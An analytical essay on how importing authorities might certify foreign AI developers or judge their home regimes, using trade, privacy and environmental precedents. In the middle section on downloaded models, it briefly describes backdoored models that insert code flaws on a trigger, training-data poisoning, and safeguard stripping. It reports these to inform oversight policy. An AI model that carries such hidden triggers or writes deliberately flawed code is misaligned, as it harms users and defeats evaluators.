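Developers now have official grounds for worrying about this. In September 2026, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI described how Chinese companies had copied abilities from American models by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and puts the volume at billions of tokens over millions of requests. The companies reached the models through proxies and shared subscriptions, and some of their methods aimed to extract the models'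 written reasoning. The agencies think the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

An auditor wants much the same things as someone trying to copy a model through distillation: many answers, the reasoning behind them and a version without safeguards. The developer can reduce the risk of copying by keeping the test results on its own computers and limiting how many questions auditors ask, but asking fewer questions weakens the test. Sending everything through the home regulator can protect secrets, but the audit is useful abroad only if that regulator's government is willing to release the conclusions.

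When an auditor can't get access, the importing authority has to find out whether the developer or its government is responsible. It could require the developer to apply to its government for permission, and ask the government to answer in writing by a set date. A refusal would count towards a finding about the country, while a failure to apply would count against the developer.

### What the Schrems II judgment did to private promises

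The auditors may get in, and the developer may promise in good faith to keep its safeguards. In a case about personal data, the EU's highest court considered how far such a promise can be relied on.

EU law lets companies send personal data abroad in several ways. The European Commission can decide that a country protects data adequately, which is a form of regime finding. Its decision on the United States, called Privacy Shield, covered American companies that signed up to a set of principles. Standard contractual clauses are closer to certifying one company. The European sender and the foreign recipient can usually sign them when there is no Commission decision, and the recipient promises in them to protect the data.

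Maximillian Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, objected to Facebook's Irish company sending his data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could obtain it. In the ruling known as Schrems II, the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down Privacy Shield because American surveillance law went further than necessary and gave Europeans no effective way to challenge it in court (*The Court of Justice invalidates Decision 2016/1250*, 2020). But it upheld the standard contractual clauses because, according to *EU-US Data Transfers* (Wahl, 2020), they contain mechanisms for achieving protection "essentially equivalent" to that inside the EU.

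The court upheld the clauses, but they do not guarantee adequate protection on their own, as Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 16 July 2020, C-311/18, Schrems II* notes. A contract binds only the parties who sign it, and the US government had not signed. If American law obliges a company to hand over data, the company will have to break its promise, even if it made that promise sincerely. The court therefore required the sender to check whether the law of the recipient's country allows the recipient to keep its promise, and to stop sending data if it doesn't.

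This is a problem for anyone who hopes that certifying developers will avoid the need to judge governments, because the same surveillance law that undid the finding about the country could also defeat a contract with an individual company. In 2023 Ireland's data regulator fined Meta, Facebook's parent, €1.2 billion for transferring data under the clauses and ordered it to suspend the transfers. The remedy required government action that no company could have arranged for itself. An American executive order limited surveillance and created a body to hear Europeans' complaints, and the EU approved a successor to Privacy Shield in July 2023.

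The court did, however, leave open the option of certifying individual developers, which requires a narrower finding about a government than certifying its whole regime would. The issue is whether the government can stop a developer from keeping its promises. A country with no AI safety law might still leave its developers free to keep them, while a country with excellent safety laws might also have the power to suspend those laws in secret.

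European companies have had to assess foreign surveillance law themselves, which is difficult for a small business. An AI authority should assess each country's laws once and publish its findings.

### Which orders would matter

Only some government orders would make an AI safety certificate unreliable. A state that demands a user's conversations invades that person's privacy but doesn't make the model more dangerous. A safety authority should worry more about orders to remove a safeguard, conceal an incident, hide a model from auditors or supply a different version from the one they tested. It could name those orders in the certificate and leave privacy to data regulators.

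If a foreign company stores encrypted files for a European customer who keeps the key, a government that seizes the files cannot read them. But the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's data regulators, advised that it could find no effective technical protection when the recipient has to read the data to do its job. Hosted chatbots have this problem because they have to process users' questions in readable form. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner applied this reasoning to DeepSeek, reporting its app to Apple and Google as illegal because the company had not shown that data sent to China got protection equivalent to the EU's.

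The better way to protect the model itself is to move it out of the government's reach. If a local cloud company runs a fixed copy of the weights, the developer's government can't alter that copy by ordering the developer to change it. That government can still influence the next version, so the authority would need to check updates before the host installed them.

The authority could also require developers to report any order that conflicts with their certificates. The European clauses contain a similar duty. This duty fails when the order forbids the developer to disclose it, so the absence of a report is only weak evidence that no such order exists.

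A government order can also make every certified developer in a country break its undertakings at once. Suppose an authority certifies five developers in one country, and each has a 10 per cent chance of breaking its undertakings in a given year for reasons of its own. The chance that all five do so in the same year is 1 in 100,000. If there is instead a 10 per cent chance that the government orders all five to do so, the chance rises to 1 in 10, however good the audits of the individual developers are.

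### How exporters prove their independence in trade cases

American anti-dumping law offers a way to presume that a government controls its country's exporters while letting individual companies contest that presumption. Dumping means selling goods abroad at an unfairly low price, and the importing country can add a duty to make up the difference. When the goods come from what the law calls a non-market economy, such as China, the Commerce Department presumes that the government controls every exporter and applies one duty rate to all of them.

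An exporter can earn a separate rate by showing that the government doesn't control its exports, either in law or in fact. On the law, Commerce looks for restrictions in the company's licences and for legislation that leaves companies to run themselves. On the facts, it asks whether the company

- sets its export prices without government approval,
- negotiates and signs its own contracts,
- chooses its own managers, and
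- keeps what it earns and decides what to do with the profits.

In a 2012 case about Chinese solar cells, Commerce examined two companies in detail and gave them rates of 31.73 and 18.32 per cent. Another 59 exporters proved their independence and got 25.96 per cent, a rate based on the results for the first two. Everyone else faced 249.96 per cent. This gap gives companies a strong reason to fill in the forms, and Commerce doesn't need to examine each one's prices.

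Commerce has since become stricter about ownership. After a long court fight over diamond saw blades, it decided that a company with a majority government owner normally fails the test, because the owner can exercise control at any time. In 2016, a World Trade Organization panel ruled that the presumption broke the rules on dumping, which generally entitle each exporter to its own rate.

An AI authority could use the same structure. It would first presume that a government with sweeping powers can direct its developers, then consider evidence about each company's shareholders, managers, state contracts and subsidised computing. This would distinguish a company whose main customer is the army from one that sells translation software to tourists. It might also show which companies a government could influence informally, without a traceable order.

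But the trade test concerns ordinary business. If officials have let a company set its own prices for five years, they will probably do so next year too, and a mistake costs some duty revenue. The AI authority has to consider what the government could do in a crisis. A private company with no state shareholders and managers of its own choosing can pass every part of the trade test and still receive a binding order. Its independence makes an order less likely to come through its board, but doesn't give it a right to refuse.

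### State power over developers in China and the United States

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work. A company that received an improper demand would have little prospect of fighting it in an independent court. There seems to be no public case of Beijing ordering a developer to weaken a model sold abroad, though such an order would presumably be secret. But Beijing openly influences what models will say. Rules from 2023 require public AI services in China to uphold "core socialist values", and developers build that into models that foreigners then download.

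The best-documented attempt to make a developer drop its safeguards comes from the United States. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic a deadline to lift restrictions on the military's use of its Claude models, which the company would not allow to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that fire without human involvement. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that the Pentagon threatened either to declare the company a "supply chain risk" or to use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the interests of national defence, to force it to adapt the model to military needs. Anthropic described the second threat as an attempt to compel it to remove the safeguards.

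Anthropic refused, and in March the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. The company says this has cost it billions of dollars in business. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes the dissenting judge, who did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

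Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argued in November that the full court would probably rehear it.

The government had a real interest in not having its army rely on software whose supplier may object to how it is used, and a buyer is entitled to choose another supplier. But for a foreign authority that certifies developers, the threat to compel a change matters more than the lost contracts. A certificate that recorded Anthropic's restrictions would have remained accurate because the company accepted the penalty. A smaller company, or one with more military business, might have given in.

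The American dispute was public, and a company was able to take the government to court and win at least once. That is a large difference from China, and it should lower an importing country's estimate of how often a secret order will undermine an American developer's certificate, though not to zero, because American surveillance orders can include a ban on disclosure. A third country such as Brazil would want to ask both governments the same questions, even if it ended up with different answers.

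### Bans on DeepSeek and other Chinese models

Many governments have skipped these questions and restricted models based on their country of origin. After DeepSeek's chatbot became popular in January 2025, Australia ordered agencies to remove the company's products from government devices, Taiwan barred public bodies from using them, and several South Korean ministries blocked access. Texas and other American states made similar rules. The Czech Republic banned DeepSeek's products from its public administration that July, but exempted open models that run locally without contacting the company's servers.

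These are mostly rules about what officials may use, so they need less justification than closing a market. A government can choose its own suppliers, and if it wrongly rejects a safe chatbot, its staff can use a different one. The usual concern was data. In an April 2025 report, a US House committee called DeepSeek's website and app a direct channel for gathering intelligence on Americans, according to CyberScoop. That argument is strong for a service that runs in China, where the state can demand access to what users type.

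In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on open-weight models that American businesses run themselves (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026). The report examined three companies. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for about 80,000 customer exchanges a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families on more than a trivial scale. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, had built its flagship model on one from Moonshot AI, and the public found out only when an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model.

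The chairs made 12 recommendations, none of which is law. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the recommendations would bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, set up systematic evaluations of Chinese models, and create an "AI bill of materials" listing the models in a product. They would not bar the models from the American market as a whole.

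### How much origin reveals about a downloaded model

The argument about user data barely applies when the buyer runs the model. Airbnb's versions run on servers in the United States, and the committees accepted that this substantially reduces the risk of user data reaching China. Model weights cannot send data unless the surrounding software allows it, and the buyer can cut off the connection. The government's remaining opportunities to interfere depend on how the buyer gets the model.

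| How the buyer uses the model | What the developer's government could order |
|---|---|
| The developer's own service | Reading users' data, changing the model or cutting off access at any time |
| A copy on a local company's servers | Changes to future versions |
| A downloaded copy on the buyer's computers | Changes to future versions |

All three leave the possibility that the model was flawed from the start, which is the chairs' best argument about downloaded weights. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) notes that they cite researchers who found that some Chinese models write less secure code when a prompt mentions politically sensitive subjects. In tests that the American security company CrowdStrike published in November 2025, DeepSeek R1 produced code with serious flaws 19 per cent of the time without such triggers, and 27 per cent of the time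 when the prompt described an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike had downloaded the weights, so running the model locally would not have prevented the flaws. It suspected an accidental side effect of political training more than sabotage, but the flaws could harm a customer either way.

A developer could also deliberately hide behaviour in a model. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour, and an evaluator who never tried the right trigger would have passed the model. If nobody can reliably test for hidden behaviour, it makes some sense to ask who had a motive to put it there. A buyer running a power grid might reasonably decline a model from a rival state for that reason alone.

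Origin is still a poor guide to most other risks. CrowdStrike found its effect by testing a model, and the committees attribute the problem to only some Chinese models. An outsider might also corrupt a model from a friendly country by planting documents where its developers collect training data. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 such documents were enough to insert a simple trigger in models of several sizes.

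Some of the chairs' other evidence concerns dangers that a buying ban would not reduce. They report that an attacker used a DeepSeek model in breaches of South Korean banks, and that someone could strip most of the safeguards from a powerful model by the Chinese company Zhipu for about $4,400. These are good reasons to worry about the release of open weights, but attackers could still use the weights if the government banned federal purchases and Airbnb stopped using Qwen.

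The comparison with Huawei, whose network equipment Congress paid billions of dollars to replace, overstates how dependent companies are on Chinese models. DoorDash estimated that one Chinese model embedded in a larger system would take up to six months to replace, but said it could switch most of its other uses to different models almost immediately. A company that has downloaded a model can also keep using it if the developer changes its terms. The chairs' argument about tracing is stronger, since a renamed model can pass through several products before anyone recognises it. A bill of materials would help trace models from any country.

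Chinese commentators see these measures as protectionism. *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), published by Global Times, a newspaper controlled by the Chinese Communist Party, quoted experts who called the inquiry politically driven and warned of higher costs for American companies. The newspaper has an obvious interest, but so do the chairs, who want Washington to support American open-weight models as an alternative. The case for the restrictions would be easier to believe if a Chinese developer could do something to escape them. Bot Mutiny mentions a narrow waiver process for federal use. If a waiver depended on published criteria, such as local hosting, a fixed version and good results in tests for hidden behaviour, it would work somewhat like a separate duty rate. A waiver granted only because an agency had no other choice would give developers no reason to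 improve.

A rule based on origin also has to define origin. Anysphere, an American company, made its model by further training a Chinese one, and American agencies say the Chinese developer had copied abilities from American models. A customs officer can ask where a factory is, but for this model an authority would have to decide whether the country of origin is the one where training started, the one where it finished, or the one whose government can still order a change.

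## Fairness to developers in weak-regime states

A ban based on national origin shuts out a country's careful developers along with its careless ones. A careful developer could object to this in four steps:

1. Access to a market should depend on conduct that a company controls.
2. A company doesn't control its government's laws or the quality of its regulator.
3. A regime finding makes access depend on those laws and that regulator.
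4. Therefore a careful company in a weak-regime state should have some way to earn access by itself.

The third step only describes what a regime finding does, so the argument depends on the first two.

The first claim is too strong as it stands. When foot-and-mouth disease breaks out, importing countries ban beef from the whole affected area, including from farmers whose cattle are healthy. Few people think those farmers deserve an exception, because the disease spreads quickly and inspectors can miss it early on. If a cheap test could show with certainty that a herd was healthy, refusing to use it would be much harder to defend.

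The argument could rest on a weaker premise, that an authority able to tell careful companies from careless ones at a reasonable cost should let a company show which kind it is. The complaint then gets stronger as audits improve. At present auditors can't rule out serious deception, so an authority has some excuse for being wary, but much less for refusing to look at any evidence.

The second premise is true of a start-up but less true of a national champion. A company that lobbied its government to leave AI unregulated can't reasonably complain that foreigners hold the lack of regulation against it.

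### Oversight is part of safety

One reply is that good oversight makes a developer safer, so two developers with the same practices may not be equally safe. Suppose A, in weakly regulated South, and C, in well-regulated North, each have a 10 per cent chance of a serious lapse next year. If North's regulator would catch and correct four lapses in five, C's chance of an uncorrected lapse is 2 per cent, while A's is still 10 per cent if nobody is watching. An authority that treated A and C identically would ignore this difference.

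The reply justifies asking more of A, such as more frequent audits, a deposit or a duty to report incidents directly to the importing country. It justifies excluding A only if nothing A could offer would make up for the missing regulator. A regulator's powers to prosecute managers and seize documents are hard to replace, since a private auditor has neither. But a developer can replace a good part of what a regulator does by agreeing to surprise inspections and putting money at risk.

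### Exceptions and the people left behind

Another reply is that certifying strong companies individually leaves the rest of their country worse off, because their government then has less reason to build a regulator.

This could be true without settling what is fair to A. An authority that keeps A out to put pressure on South is harming A for other people's benefit, much as Mexico's airlines suffered for their regulator's failings. Governments do sometimes impose burdens like this, but they should have good reason to expect the pressure to work. If South's government doesn't care about A's exports, A loses its market without any benefit to South's residents.

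Small developers have a better complaint about individual certification. Brundage and colleagues' cheapest level of audit costs at least $300,000. That is 60 per cent of a company's annual sales in the market if it sells $500,000 there, and 0.06 per cent if it sells $500 million. So the companies with the least influence over their government would also be the least able to afford certification when its regime falls short.

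An authority could charge small companies lower fees, or accept one audit for several companies that build on the same model. But it shouldn't excuse a small company with a dangerous model, because the company's size doesn't change what an attacker could do with the model. The international monitoring service that Trager and colleagues propose wouldn't help a small developer whose government isn't interested, because only a government can ask for it.

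Developers in strong regimes have the opposite complaint. If C spends €2 million a year satisfying North's regulator and €1 million on an audit for the importing country, it pays €3 million in total, while A pays only for the audit. (The amounts are invented.) C can fairly ask the importing country not to repeat checks that North has already done well, but it has a weaker case against checks that North never did or did badly.

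### American gasoline and Venezuelan refineries

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has twice ruled on when an importing country may refuse to assess foreign producers individually, first in a dispute about gasoline.

In 1990 Congress told the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to require cleaner gasoline in the most polluted cities. Gasoline sold elsewhere had to stay as clean as it had been in 1990, so that refiners couldn't move pollutants from the city gasoline into the rest. The EPA therefore needed a record of 1990 gasoline quality to use as a baseline.

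Domestic refiners used their own baselines. A refiner without direct records of its 1990 gasoline could estimate its baseline from records of the ingredients, or from later data adjusted for changes at the refinery. The EPA did not offer foreign refiners individual baselines and instead regulated their gasoline through importers. Importers could use only direct 1990 records, which just one of them had. The others had to meet the statutory baseline, which approximated the American average for 1990.

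Suppose two identical refineries, one in Texas and one in Venezuela, both scored 120 in 1990 on a pollution scale where the average was 100. The Texan refinery could keep selling gasoline at 120, but an importer of the Venezuelan gasoline had to bring its yearly average down to 100, perhaps by also buying cleaner gasoline.

Venezuela, joined by Brazil, complained in 1995 about United States rules on gasoline. WTO's *United States* (1996) contains both the panel's initial ruling and the Appellate Body's decision on appeal. The panel found that the United States had treated imported gasoline less favourably than identical domestic gasoline. On appeal, the United States argued that an exception for conserving natural resources covered its rules. The Appellate Body agreed that the exception could apply to such rules, since clean air counts as a natural resource. But it rejected the defence because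 a government that uses the exception must also avoid "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination" and disguised restrictions on trade, and the United States had not met this condition.

The United States had said it couldn't easily verify baselines on foreign soil or enforce its law against foreign companies. It added that because gasoline from different refineries gets mixed, importers would be tempted to name whichever refinery had the most convenient baseline.

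The Appellate Body accepted that these difficulties were partly real. It rejected the defence because of two things the United States had failed to do:

- It had not seriously explored cooperation with the Venezuelan and Brazilian governments, although it had agreements with other countries for getting evidence in tax and competition cases.
- It had considered what the statutory baseline would cost domestic refiners, and spared them for that reason, but nothing in the record showed that it had considered the cost to foreign refiners.

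The panel had also pointed out that American officials already relied on foreign companies' data in anti-dumping cases, and turned to other information only when a company supplied no data or they couldn't verify what it supplied. The EPA could have done the same, using the statutory baseline only where a refinery's data were missing or nobody could tell where the gasoline came from.

The EPA proposed individual baselines for some foreign gasoline in 1994, but Congress refused to fund them. The Appellate Body held the United States responsible for Congress's actions as well as the EPA's. An AI authority therefore couldn't excuse itself by saying its legislature never funded foreign audits.

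The case helps developer A less than it first appears to. A foreign refiner gained from an individual baseline only if its 1990 gasoline had been dirtier than the American average, so careful refiners had little reason to want one. The ruling protected the dirtier foreign refiners because the United States had let its own dirty refiners keep their individual baselines. If it had held every refiner to the statutory baseline, there might have been no discrimination. An AI authority that demanded the same evidence from domestic and foreign developers would likewise be in a much stronger position than one that audited domestic developers and excluded foreign ones.

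### The route the EPA then opened

In August 1997 the EPA allowed foreign refiners to apply for individual baselines. Its *Regulation of Fuels and Fuel Additives* (1997) sets out the conditions, several of which would suit a developer in a weak-regime state.

A refiner had to accept announced and unannounced inspections and keep its gasoline separate from other refineries' gasoline all the way to the American port. An independent inspector approved by the EPA checked it at the port of loading, and the importer tested it again on arrival. The refiner also had to post a bond of one cent for each gallon it shipped in a year, which would be $5 million for 500 million gallons, and appoint an agent in Washington to receive legal papers.

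A state-owned refinery that used an individual baseline gave up its immunity from American enforcement of these EPA rules. If a foreign government kept inspectors out, the EPA could withdraw the refiner's baseline, even if the refiner had wanted to let them in. A later American fuel rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), has the same condition. A company can therefore qualify individually, but it risks losing that status if its government blocks inspections.

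The EPA worried that only refiners with dirty gasoline would apply for individual baselines, while clean ones would keep the statutory baseline, which was looser than their own would have been. It therefore monitored all imported conventional gasoline. If average emissions of nitrogen oxides over three years exceeded 1,465 milligrams per mile, it would tighten the requirement for gasoline from refiners without an individual baseline. That would have protected air quality, but it would also have imposed a stricter requirement on refiners who had not caused the problem.

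That did not happen in the first assessment. According to EPA's *Baseline Requirements for Gasoline Produced by Foreign Refiners* (2000), imports in 1998 and 1999 averaged 1,374 milligrams, about 6 per cent below the benchmark. The individual route evidently didn't ruin the overall quality of imports. But an average can't show whether the refiners that used the route sent dirtier gasoline, since cleaner shipments from others could have offset theirs.

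American refiners now said that they were the ones being treated unfairly. They had to use their own baselines even if the statutory one would have been easier, while foreign refiners could choose. The EPA replied that giving everyone the choice would make a much larger pool of gasoline dirtier, and that forcing every foreign refiner to have a baseline could disrupt supplies. More than 40 per cent of the gasoline imported to the east coast in 1996 had arrived in ad hoc shipments, when prices made the trip worthwhile. The EPA's reply was sensible, but the complaint was partly fair. An AI authority that lets foreign developers choose between a certificate and a milder default should expect domestic developers to ask for the same choice.

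The comparison with AI holds for records and access, which can both require a foreign company's cooperation, but not for testing. A laboratory can measure the sulphur in a tanker of gasoline the same way every time, but no test of a model shows how well its developer protects the weights.

### Average carbon figures and efficient producers

Companies now make a similar complaint about carbon charges, where a producer without usable data of its own gets an average or a default.

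The United Kingdom will begin its own carbon border charge in January 2027. Importers can use verified emissions data, but otherwise the government plans to use one global average for each product, based on the UK's main suppliers. Porterfield (2026), in *Global Default Values under the UK CBAM*, argues that this punishes efficient producers and rewards dirty ones. He cites an estimate by UK Steel, an industry group, that the dirtiest Chinese steel could enter at an 86 per cent discount. If the charge is proportional to emissions, a discount that large would require the steel to emit about seven times the default, so the estimate probably depends on other details of the scheme.

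Porterfield's remedy is to use an accurate average for each country. This would be fairer than a global average to a typical American steelmaker, but not to every efficient steelmaker. In an invented example, the global average is 2.0 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, the American average is 1.0 and the Indian average is 2.6. An American plant that emits 1.0 would pay for what it emits. An efficient Indian plant that emits 1.2 would pay for 2.6, instead of 2.0 under the global average. The Indian plant is in the same position as developer A, and only the use of its own data would help it. Porterfield writes for the Climate Leadership Council, an American group that promotes the "carbon advantage" of US manufacturers, which may explain why he concentrates on countries.

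The European scheme sets national default values and lets individual plants use their own verified data, but efficient producers still complain. In *Getting CBAM's Emissions Measurement and Verification Right*, Rooper (2026), also of the Council, reports that for some products the EU assumed all American producers use the most polluting method. Verified data cannot be used until 2027, so buyers are placing orders based on the defaults, and American firms are finding it hard to win new sales.

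This is probably temporary, and the firms may recover some of the lost business once verification works. But the right to prove their own performance is of little use to them until someone can check the evidence. An AI authority with too few auditors would face the same complaint.

### Turtle-safe shrimp from the wrong country

The second WTO dispute comes closer to a regime finding, because the United States certified countries. Sea turtles drown in shrimp nets, so American boats had to fit turtle excluder devices, which let turtles escape. A 1989 law, Section 609, banned imports of shrimp caught with equipment that could harm turtles. It exempted a country if the State Department certified that the country had comparable protection for turtles or that its fishing posed no threat to them.

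In *US Shrimp*, Howse and Neven (2003) explain that the department applied the law only to the Caribbean area until environmental groups sued it in 1995. The US Court of International Trade then ordered it to apply the ban worldwide from May 1996. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO.

In 1998, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that protecting turtles was a legitimate reason to restrict trade and that a country could, in principle, make market access depend on foreign governments' policies. Regime findings for AI therefore aren't unlawful in themselves. The United States lost the case because of how it had applied its law.

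In practice, the United States had certified countries only if they required essentially the same devices as American law did, regardless of what else they did to protect turtles. It had negotiated a turtle agreement with countries in the Americas but made no serious attempt to negotiate one with the four complainants before the ban. It had also given Caribbean countries technical help and three years to adapt, whereas the Asian countries had about four months.

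The objection most relevant to developer A concerned individual boats. While the case was before the WTO, the United States refused shrimp from uncertified countries even if the boat that caught it had used a device as good as an American one. The Appellate Body found this "difficult to reconcile with the declared policy objective". The policy seemed designed more to make other governments copy American rules than to save turtles.

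The United States kept the law and issued new guidelines in 1999. A country could now earn certification with a different programme if it was "comparable in effectiveness" to the American one. Officials had to consider local fishing conditions and, before refusing certification, explain why and suggest what the country could do to earn it. The guidelines also allowed imports of shrimp caught with turtle excluder devices in uncertified countries.

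Malaysia argued that this still forced American policy on other countries, and that the United States had to conclude an agreement before restricting imports. WTO's *United States* (2001), the second Appellate Body ruling, rejected both arguments. It held that serious, good-faith efforts to negotiate were enough. It also held that a test of comparable effectiveness left governments free to choose methods suited to their own waters, and that the United States didn't have to write special rules for each country in advance.

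The United States won with a scheme that mainly judged countries but also let individual shipments qualify for entry. The Appellate Body didn't say whether the scheme would have passed without the provision for individual shipments, but its 1998 reasoning suggests that omitting it would have been risky.

### Single shipments and half-converted fleets

Some environmental groups thought individual certification was a mistake. A country could fit turtle excluder devices on the few boats that supplied American buyers and let the others go on drowning turtles. A boat might also remove its device when fishing for other buyers.

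The groups had some success in the American courts. In 1996 the Court of International Trade stopped the State Department from admitting turtle-safe shrimp from uncertified countries, which is why the United States was refusing such shrimp when the WTO reviewed its policy. The department began admitting the shrimp again in 1998, after an appeals court set that ruling aside on procedural grounds. The groups sued again, and the trade court decided that the practice violated Section 609. Malaysia cited this decision at the WTO as a sign that the guidelines might not last, but the Appellate Body noted that the decision had not changed how officials applied them. In 2002 a federal appeals court disagreed and upheld the practice.

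The lawyers were arguing about what Congress meant, but half-converted fleets are also a practical worry. Suppose a country has 100 shrimp boats, 20 of which supply the United States. If the United States accepts single shipments, those 20 boats fit turtle devices and the country's government does nothing more. If the United States accepts shrimp only from certified countries, the government makes all 100 boats fit the devices with probability *p*, and otherwise none do. The expected number of boats with devices is 100*p*, so the stricter policy protects more turtles if *p* is above 20 per cent and fewer if it is below.

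For AI, *p* is the chance that excluding a country's careful developers will make its government regulate the others. It may be high for a small country that depends on exports, and is probably low for a rival power with a large home market. The example also treats all boats as equally harmful, although the 20 that convert may already have been killing the fewest turtles.

A company-wide certificate would prevent the AI equivalent of removing the device between trips. It would do nothing about the other 80 boats.

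The State Department has since also approved fisheries in uncertified countries, including Australia's Northern Prawn Fishery. A fishery is easier to supervise than individual boats, and one set of rules covers everyone in it. AI has no obvious equivalent, because developers in the same city don't share a regulator of their own.

### What the rulings support

The two disputes give developer A a fairly good argument against an authority that refuses to consider its evidence, but not a right to be admitted. The authority can demand proof, charge for checking it and reject it if it is inadequate, provided the authority doesn't ask more of foreigners than it can justify.

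The disputes also suggest that an authority should approach the developer's government before claiming that foreign audits are impossible. In the gasoline case, the Appellate Body noted that the United States had not pursued the matter far enough to be refused. An authority that could show a written refusal of access would have a much better defence. The developer would still need to show that its own conduct differs from what the authority presumes about its country, as an exporter must when seeking a separate anti-dumping rate.

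When an authority judges a whole regime, asking whether it is "comparable in effectiveness" is more sensible than asking whether its laws match. South, for example, might supervise developers well through its data protection agency. But while officials could compare turtle programmes by estimating how many turtles drowned under each, nobody has an equivalent count for AI oversight. An authority would therefore have a lot of room to call a foreign regime inadequate, and a foreign government would find it hard to prove the authority wrong.

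### Rules written for goods

Gasoline and shrimp are goods. A hosted AI model is probably a service, which comes under a different WTO agreement, and downloadable weights don't clearly fit either category. In the appendix to their proposal, Trager and colleagues say it is debatable whether trade law covers AI, since no agreement deals with it specifically. They assume that it does and conclude that restrictions on uncertified countries are, at first sight, compatible with trade law.

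The services agreement is less demanding in one respect, because a government promises equal treatment to foreign suppliers only in the sectors it has listed. Most governments wrote their lists in the 1990s, but old lists can still cover new technology. In 2005 the Appellate Body decided that the United States had opened its market to foreign online gambling through an entry for "other recreational services", although American officials said they had never meant to. A government might similarly find that its entry for computer services covers chatbots.

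The services agreement also lets a government recognise another country's licences or certificates, but it must give other countries an adequate opportunity to show that theirs deserve the same. This rule fits findings about whole national regimes well. A club of countries that recognised its allies' AI regulators and refused to assess anyone else's would have trouble defending that refusal.

If a restriction broke a trade rule, the government might have to show that it was necessary. Trager and colleagues describe a test based on how important the goal is, how much the measure contributes to it, how far it restricts trade and whether a less restrictive alternative is "reasonably available". They are confident that preventing AI disasters is an important goal. They think the other factors depend on how the controls are designed, and that controls based on agreed international standards would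 probably pass if they worked.

The paper's own proposal may have trouble with the last part of the test. It would exclude every product containing AI from an uncertified country, and a complaining government could say that auditing the developer would restrict trade less. The importing country would answer that audits can't yet detect a determined deception. That answer is reasonable today, but it would get weaker if audits improved. It also wouldn't work for an importer that relied on the same kind of audit for its own developers. International AI standards of the kind described in the paper don't exist yet, so a club acting now would have to defend rules it had written itself.

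### Security claims and missing judges

A government could avoid many of these arguments by claiming a security exception. WTO agreements let a country take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The United States has long maintained that only the country claiming the exception can judge whether it applies. WTO panels have disagreed. In 2019, a panel in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine decided that it could check whether an emergency in international relations existed. In 2022, other panels rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium.

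The security exception covers matters such as nuclear materials, the arms trade and action in wartime or another international emergency. It might cover a model that helps people attack power stations, but probably wouldn't cover a general concern that foreign developers are careless, unless relations with their government were already very bad. A successful security claim would be the worst result for a careful developer, because the importing country would no longer have to show that it had treated the developer fairly.

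Enforcement is also uncertain. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. While that lasts, a government that loses before a panel can keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing to a body with no judges. The EU, China, Brazil and some others have agreed to arbitrate appeals among themselves, but the United States has not. A US restriction on AI could therefore break WTO rules for years without a final ruling against it, though affected countries might retaliate on their own.

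Companies can't bring cases to the WTO. Venezuela and Brazil argued for their refiners, and developer A would need South's government to do the same. That government, whose weak oversight kept A out of the market, would have to decide whether a dispute lasting several years was worth the trouble.

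## Designs that combine the two

Under its revised shrimp rules, the United States assessed whole countries but also admitted shrimp caught by turtle-safe methods from countries that had failed the assessment. An AI authority could similarly admit any developer that has its own certificate or whose home country's regime has been approved. It could instead require both, or use its assessment of the national regime to decide how closely to check each developer.

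### The four developers again

A regime finding for North alone wrongly rejects A, the careful developer in South, and wrongly accepts D, the careless one in North.

If either test is enough, A can get in by passing an audit. D still gets in because of North's regulator, and B, South's careless developer, could now get in by fooling an auditor.

If the authority requires both tests, D must undergo an audit, which it will probably fail. But A remains excluded however careful it is, and an auditor may fail C, North's careful developer, by mistake.

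If the regime finding only sets the depth of the checks, the authority might check A and B thoroughly and C and D lightly, because North's regulator should have caught most of the problems with C and D. The authority could misjudge any of the four, but it wouldn't be certain to misjudge A and D.

The earlier version with twenty developers shows the trade-offs better, because nationality partly predicts conduct in it. Nine of North's ten developers are careful, as are two of South's ten. An ordinary developer test fails 20 per cent of careful developers and passes 20 per cent of careless ones. The last row of the table combines a light check in North with a thorough check in South. The light check fails 5 per cent of careful developers and passes half of careless ones, while the thorough check fails 30 per cent of careful developers and passes 5 per cent of careless ones. All these numbers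 are illustrative.

| Rule | False acceptances | False rejections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regime finding alone | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Developer test alone | 1.8 | 2.2 | 4 |
| Either is enough | 2.6 | 0.4 | 3 |
| Both required | 0.2 | 3.8 | 4 |
| Regime finding sets the depth | 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.95 |

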